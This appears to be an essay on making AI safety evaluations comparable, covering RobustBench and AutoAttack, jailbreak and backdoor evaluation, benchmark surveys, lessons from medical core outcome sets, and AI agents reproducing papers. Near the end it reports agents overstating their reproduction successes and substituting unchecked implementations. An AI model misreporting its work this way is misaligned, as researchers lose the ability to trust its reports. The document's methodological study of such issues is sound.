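RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier that are hard to test automatically: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices while classifying an image, and those that run an optimisation for each image. Such features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Croce and colleagues accepted that the rule could bias the leaderboard because they thought reliable results mattered more than including every defence.

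AutoAttack also flags a result as potentially unreliable if the attack that uses only the classifier's outputs lowers robust accuracy by more than another 0.2 points after the others have run. This is suspicious because an attack with access to the classifier's internals should normally do at least as well as one that uses only its outputs.

One model's original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack, the standard test, reduced this to 18.5%, which showed that the published claim was far too high. It also raised a warning, which showed where a further test would be worthwhile. Croce and colleagues then ran the outputs-only attack with 30 random starting points instead of one, and this reduced the figure to 7.4%.

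By the time the paper was published, the leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations, and researchers could download more than 80 of the models. For the top entry, the two columns differed by only 0.02 points. That agreement is reassuring, but it could also mean that few people had tried a substantially different attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark in its field. It also notes that the leaderboard has no ordinary models for comparison, so it doesn't show how much accuracy users lose by choosing a robust one. The newest robust models lose less than the early ones, but the gap is still substantial.

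Reliable measurement let researchers see which ideas had helped under one set of rules, but it didn't solve the problem it measured. The best RobustBench entries were still variants of the 2018 defence. Croce and colleagues warn that resistance to small pixel changes doesn't make a classifier safe in real use, where an attacker may be able to change an image's colours or place an object in the scene.

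### What is missing for language models

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (June 2026) stated that standard attacks such as AutoAttack had largely solved this problem for image classifiers, but that jailbreak evaluation still had no equivalent. A year earlier, Rando and colleagues had explained why one would be hard to build.

Harm has no agreed formal definition, so a standard attack would also need a standard judge. Any error in the judge would affect both the search for attacks and the final score. Human judges don't fully solve this, since non-experts may not know whether instructions for something dangerous would work.

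Researchers also haven't agreed on which prompts an attacker may use. For images, the limit follows from the task, since turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and getting the answer "dog" isn't an interesting attack. A harmful response from a language model is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually allow any prompt. But they still have to exclude some, such as a request to repeat harmful text that the user supplied, because the response gives the user nothing new.

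Strong attacks on language models are also harder to find, because a prompt consists of separate words, so an attack can't follow the gradient in tiny steps as it can with pixels. Both position papers from 2025 report that people still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did. The check with an unlimited attacker also stops being useful, because even unlimited automated attacks often failed without a lot of manual work.

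In the later version of their paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026), Rando and colleagues extend the argument to other fields. They check six research areas for seven difficulties, such as defining success and limiting the attacker. Backdoors and other data poisoning have all seven, while jailbreaks and unlearning have six each. Unlearning became much harder to define once researchers wanted to remove whole subjects instead of particular training examples. For backdoors in large language models, a proper comparison may require training a clean model from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars.

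Missing definitions can't fully explain bespoke tests. A program can check whether a backdoor works in an image classifier as easily as it can check an adversarial example, yet researchers who remove backdoors from these classifiers haven't settled on a common protocol either. One reason may be that they have no agreed limit on the trigger comparable to the 8/255 limit on adversarial perturbations. The academic rewards for new methods and benchmarks probably matter as well.

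Much of the case for adaptive testing also comes from a small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2019 guidelines, and the papers led by Tramèr, Nasr, Qi and Rando. The broken defences are strong evidence in themselves, but the six papers are not independent opinions about how the field should work.

### Restoring a definition, or automating the attacker

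Some researchers want to test language models more like image models, by setting fixed limits on the attacker. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a limit on how unusual an attacker's text may be, based on how often its short sequences of words or word fragments occur in ordinary text. It also counts the computing operations each attack needs. Researchers can then compare different attacks under the same limits, but a defence that passes the test could still fail against an attacker who ignores them.

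Schwinn and colleagues suggest simpler goals. A developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only after a particular hidden input, and researchers could then compete to extract the key. Everyone would know that a successful attack exists, and they wouldn't need a judge to recognise it. Rando and colleagues also favour smaller, well-defined problems for scientific work, but accept that demonstrating a real and immediate danger can be valuable without a precise definition of harm.

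Both teams discuss objections to their views. One is that researchers may be struggling with measurement because they are finally working on real security problems instead of artificial ones. A method could do well on a simplified task and still fail in a product, where attackers can target the filters and other software around the model. Language also gives defenders an advantage they lacked with images, because a filter can examine the meaning of a request and its answer. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for such filters. These objections are good reasons not to judge defences only on simplified tasks, although they don't make success rates from different tests comparable.

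A standard could also leave the choice of attack open and rely on outside experts to find the best one, but this takes a lot of resources. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that few outsiders would have the resources or incentive to re-test language-model defences. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, but their team of 14 included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the study doesn't show that a typical university group could do the same.

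AI agents might reduce the effort such work takes. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences of image classifiers when given the paper and the code. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time on simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13% on code from real research projects. The best result on the real code was 21%. These figures are from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the much stronger agents of late 2026 can do.

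The study also found two obstacles that better agents won't necessarily remove. The team selected 211 papers with public code but could run the defences from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Researchers also get little credit for breaking a single defence, so published studies usually break eight or more at once. As a result, years may pass before somebody else seriously tests a new defence.

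## What would make results comparable across papers?

Researchers already have plenty of safety benchmarks. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 of them, released between 2018 and 2026. Only 7 reached its top tier, "Popular", and Solanke classed the code repositories of 137 as stale.

Neither figure directly measures use. Solanke put a benchmark in the top tier if researchers treated it as a standard or cited it often, but citation counts can misrepresent use. In medicine, Barnes, Kirkham and colleagues (2017), in *Citation analysis did not provide a reliable assessment*, found that citations were a poor guide to how many trials used a recommended set of measurements. A repository that nobody updates may still work if it holds only a fixed list of prompts, but testing code tends to break without updates because it depends on other software.

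The catalogue also lists scores that share a name but measure different things. "Accuracy" can mean the share of short factual questions a model answers correctly (in the benchmark SimpleQA) or the share of cases in which it follows explicit rules (in RuLES). A "safety score" can measure whether a model withholds forbidden information (in NESSiE) or how safely it handles medical requests (in MedSafetyBench). Solanke acknowledges that nobody has systematically counted such cases across the catalogue, so it is unclear how common they are.

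Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (January 2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found problems with what the scores mean:

- 81% tested only risks that their creators had defined in advance, such as jailbreaks from a fixed list.
- 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which treat a mildly harmful answer and working instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.
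- 38% based their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

Yu and colleagues also calculate that two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in real risk, depending on how often users make the requests each system handles badly.

Both surveys cover much more than the four fields discussed so far, so their percentages don't apply directly to concept erasure or backdoor removal. But the surveys suggest why another benchmark seldom helps by itself. It adds scores that readers can't compare with the old ones, and it doesn't change who chooses the tests, what the metrics mean or how much work it takes to rerun a competing method.

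### A common minimum test

Each paper could report results on one small shared test alongside the tests its authors choose. This would give papers a common test, which many now lack, and still leave room for adaptive attacks. It would also add little work. If ten papers each use their own protocol, running every method under every protocol takes $10 \times 9 = 90$ evaluations beyond those already done. A shared test would add only ten, one per team.

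For backdoor removal, the minimum could be attack success and clean accuracy, before and after the defence, on one fixed set of poisoned models.

Medical researchers have tried something similar since the 1980s. A core outcome set is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every clinical trial for a particular disease should measure. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, searched for studies of how many trials follow these lists and found them for only 17 of 337 sets. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Eleven sets had data on this share, and for eight of them at least one study found that it was 20% or less.

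Researchers often measured the obvious outcome and skipped the others. In one group of chronic pain trials, 99% measured pain but only 7% measured how well patients got on with other people. Backdoor papers that report attack success without clean accuracy have a similar gap.

The arthritis set is short, with seven outcomes and an eighth for long trials. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* reports that more trials used it after the American and European drug regulators endorsed it in 1996 and 1998.

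A short list isn't enough, however. In the review by Hughes and colleagues, a set with just one outcome had only 3% uptake among trials. Shorey, Williamson and Dodd (2025), in *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake*, compared two sets from 2018. Of 19 later trials for a skin disease, 12 planned to measure all six outcomes in its set. Of 24 trials for a lung disease, none planned to measure all 18 outcomes in its set, and only one planned to measure all five that the set's creators had marked as priorities. Only the skin disease has an organisation that works out how to measure each outcome.

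This suggests that a common test for AI safety methods should be short, specify exact measurements and have the backing of somebody whose approval researchers need. Exact measurements matter more here than in medicine, because two judges can give the same jailbreak answers very different scores. The backing would probably be weaker, since a conference can only reject a paper, while a drug regulator can keep a drug off the market.

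AI researchers can run an old method on a new test, whereas doctors can't go back and measure a forgotten outcome in patients whose trial ended years ago. But attackers can adapt to a published test, a problem that arthritis trials don't have.

### Exact definitions and checked judges

To deal with confusing names, Solanke proposes that every benchmark come with a register of its metrics. The register would list exactly what each metric measures, what kind of judge it uses, how to combine the results, and where it departs from the usual definition. An entry for attack success rate might specify the share of 100 requests for which at least one of five answers gets the top mark from a particular version of a judge.

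Such entries take little work to write. Solanke's own catalogue records definitions this way, and OpenUnlearning partly does the same in code, since everyone who uses the library calculates the truth ratio the same way. Readers can use a register to see that two numbers aren't comparable, but not to convert one into the other.

Papers need to describe the model just as carefully. Yu and colleagues advise researchers to record the date they used a model, its settings and the exact instructions they gave to the model and the judge, because "GPT-4" alone is too vague. One missing detail can matter a lot, as the GCG experiment without a system message showed.

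Clear definitions don't help if the judge applies them badly, so researchers can compare several judges and check them against people. Yu and colleagues give the example of AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Its language-model judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 when compared with human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If chance alone gave 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.86 would mean the judge and the people agreed on 93% of answers.

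A single figure for the whole benchmark can still hide a judge that is harsher on one system than another. To find out, researchers need human labels for each system. With one answer per request, they can then rearrange the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues to estimate the true success rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Their two equally safe systems had expected scores of 0.46 and 0.60. The correction gives

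$$\frac{0.46 - 0.16}{0.76 - 0.16} = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.5$$

so the false difference disappears. In practice, researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample. If people label 50 real successes and the judge recognises 76% of them, that percentage has a standard error of about 6 points. A check of this size can correct a large bias but can't settle a close contest.

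### Released models and outputs

If a team releases its altered model, other researchers can test it without repeating the training. If it also releases the model's outputs, they can apply a new judge without running the model. Sharing these also reduces the risk that somebody reimplements the method badly. Researchers have already benefited from such releases, including OpenUnlearning's models and the safeguards that Qi and colleagues retested.

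Many teams release less than this. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers for released code, data and trained weights. All three were available for 33% of the papers. Another 44% lacked the weights and 13% lacked the code.

In safety research, the main problem with sharing outputs and models may be risk rather than storage. Successful jailbreak outputs can contain usable instructions, and a model may still have dangerous knowledge if unlearning was done badly. Teams might have to share such material only with vetted researchers.

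### Independent comparisons, hidden tests and upkeep

Methods tend to score better on their own developers' tests, so it helps if people with no method of their own run the comparison. Several of the re-evaluations described above did roughly this, but the work is expensive and brings little credit.

Conferences have started to include work that checks published results. The yearly Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is now an official NeurIPS track and will present 16 papers on December 10, 2026 (*MLRC 2026*, 2026). That is a small number compared with the more than 3,400 papers at NeurIPS 2025. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) proposes a separate track for papers that challenge published results.

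An independent organiser can keep the test hidden so that developers can't adjust their methods to particular questions or models. TrojAI and the NeurIPS unlearning competition both did this, though it didn't prevent every kind of overfitting. The organiser has to build the test, keep it secret and pay for the computing. A hidden test doesn't replace an adaptive attack unless the organiser employs people to design one for each entry.

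Any shared test also needs someone to repair the code, add new models and remove faulty questions. The 137 stale repositories suggest that many academic teams stop doing this. Solanke wants researchers to count maintenance as part of a benchmark's quality. Paying maintainers would address the lack of academic credit more directly, but their salaries would need funding for as long as people use the benchmark.

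Institutions have run some safety tests, including TrojAI and the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. Neither shows whether paying people to maintain an existing academic benchmark, such as HarmBench, would lead more researchers to use it unchanged.

### What conferences can require

Authors have little reason to run a common test if reviewers don't ask for it. An initiative on women's and newborn health, supported by more than 80 medical journals, could serve as a model. The study protocol *a core outcome set for perinatal interventions for congenital diaphragmatic hernia* explains that these journals expect authors to report the core outcomes, or to justify leaving them out and discuss what the omission means for their findings. A machine learning conference could apply the same rule to a common safety test.

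Conferences have already tried a milder measure, checklists of what authors should disclose. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but the rise began before the checklists. At NeurIPS, which introduced its checklist in 2019, the average yearly changes in the share of papers were:

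| What the paper reports | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | +5.0 points | +4.9 points |
| Hardware used | +0.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Experimental settings | −0.8 points | +3.1 points |

Code sharing grew at the same pace as before, while hardware reporting grew much faster. The study can't prove that the checklist caused this. But a conference can plausibly get authors to add a detail they already know, such as which computer they used. A new evaluation takes more work, so authors might resist it more.

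Someone also has to check the answers authors give on checklists. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues note that reviewers rarely do this because reading unfamiliar code takes so long. They had an AI agent audit 100 randomly chosen papers. Authors had released code for 87, but there were only 8 for which the agent found the code behind every result it traced.

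The agent could have missed some code, so 8 may be too low. But when eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the discrepancies it reported, they judged only 1.7% to be wrong and another 8.3% to be trivial. A conference could use such an agent to flag missing code for reviewers, who would then have far less to read.

### Can AI agents rerun the baselines?

If agents could rebuild published methods cheaply, teams would have less excuse for copying old scores or testing weak versions of their rivals. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper they chose one result in advance, from the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim, and set a limit on computing time. The agents' success depended heavily on what the authors had released:

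| Available to the agent | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

A run cost $12.21 on average. Counting failures, each successful reproduction cost $66, so seven baselines would cost about $460 at the same rate. But a team can't count on reproducing the particular method it needs for $66. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so a larger allowance alone probably wouldn't have made most of them succeed.

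The agents' own reports were also unreliable. One agent reported 43 successes where a separate grading model counted only 10, and another reported 19 where the grader counted 27. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. A team that used such a version as a baseline could easily beat it without learning whether its own method improves on the published one. An agent should therefore reproduce a published result before anyone runs its code on a new test.

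In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result too far from the published one. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses were the agent's fault, because no person repeated the experiments on the same computers.

The best agents of late 2026 could probably beat these success rates, since the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. In August, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reported that a fairly small model trained to replicate papers did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it hadn't been trained on.

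In the result most relevant to safety research, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents reimplement 30 published jailbreak attacks for *Jailbreak Foundry* and got success rates that differed from the reported ones by an average of only 0.26 percentage points. That average could hide larger errors, since a rate 10 points too high cancels one 10 points too low.

Agents can also check papers in bulk. In the summer of 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face held a 19-day public challenge to reproduce papers from the conference ICML. According to Abid's published summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge counted 266 as fully reproduced, but independent teams got conflicting results for 242. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants only $20 each in computing credit, according to *Reproducing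 ICML 2026*, so many attempts were probably small.

AI agents are making it easier to rerun baselines, particularly when the original code is available. More of the work then falls to the people who have to decide which result to believe when reruns disagree.

### Would a single standard invite overfitting?

Once everyone uses the same test, researchers may tune their methods to that test instead of to the problem. Yu and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. The name filter for TOFU and TrojAI's overfitted detectors showed that this can happen in these fields too. Any flaw in a standard test also affects everyone who uses it. Yu and colleagues warn that even the severity scales they recommend could become standard too early.

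But researchers can also overfit to their own tests, and outsiders are less likely to notice. AutoAttack, a single fixed test, exposed many inflated results from tests that teams had chosen themselves.

A common test also makes overfitting easier to detect, because researchers can write new requests of the same kind and run all the methods again. Suppose attackers break one defence on 10% of the public requests and 35% of the new ones, and another defence on 12% and 13%. The first defence was probably tuned to the public set. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their benchmark so that others can rebuild it every year from new papers, which limits how long anyone can tune an agent to the same tasks.

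A drawback of frequent updates is that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Maintainers can link the versions by running a few older methods on both, but this takes money and working code for those methods. Updates also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. New multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology would expose a method that had been fitted to the old ones, but they wouldn't show what an unlearned model reveals in free-form answers.
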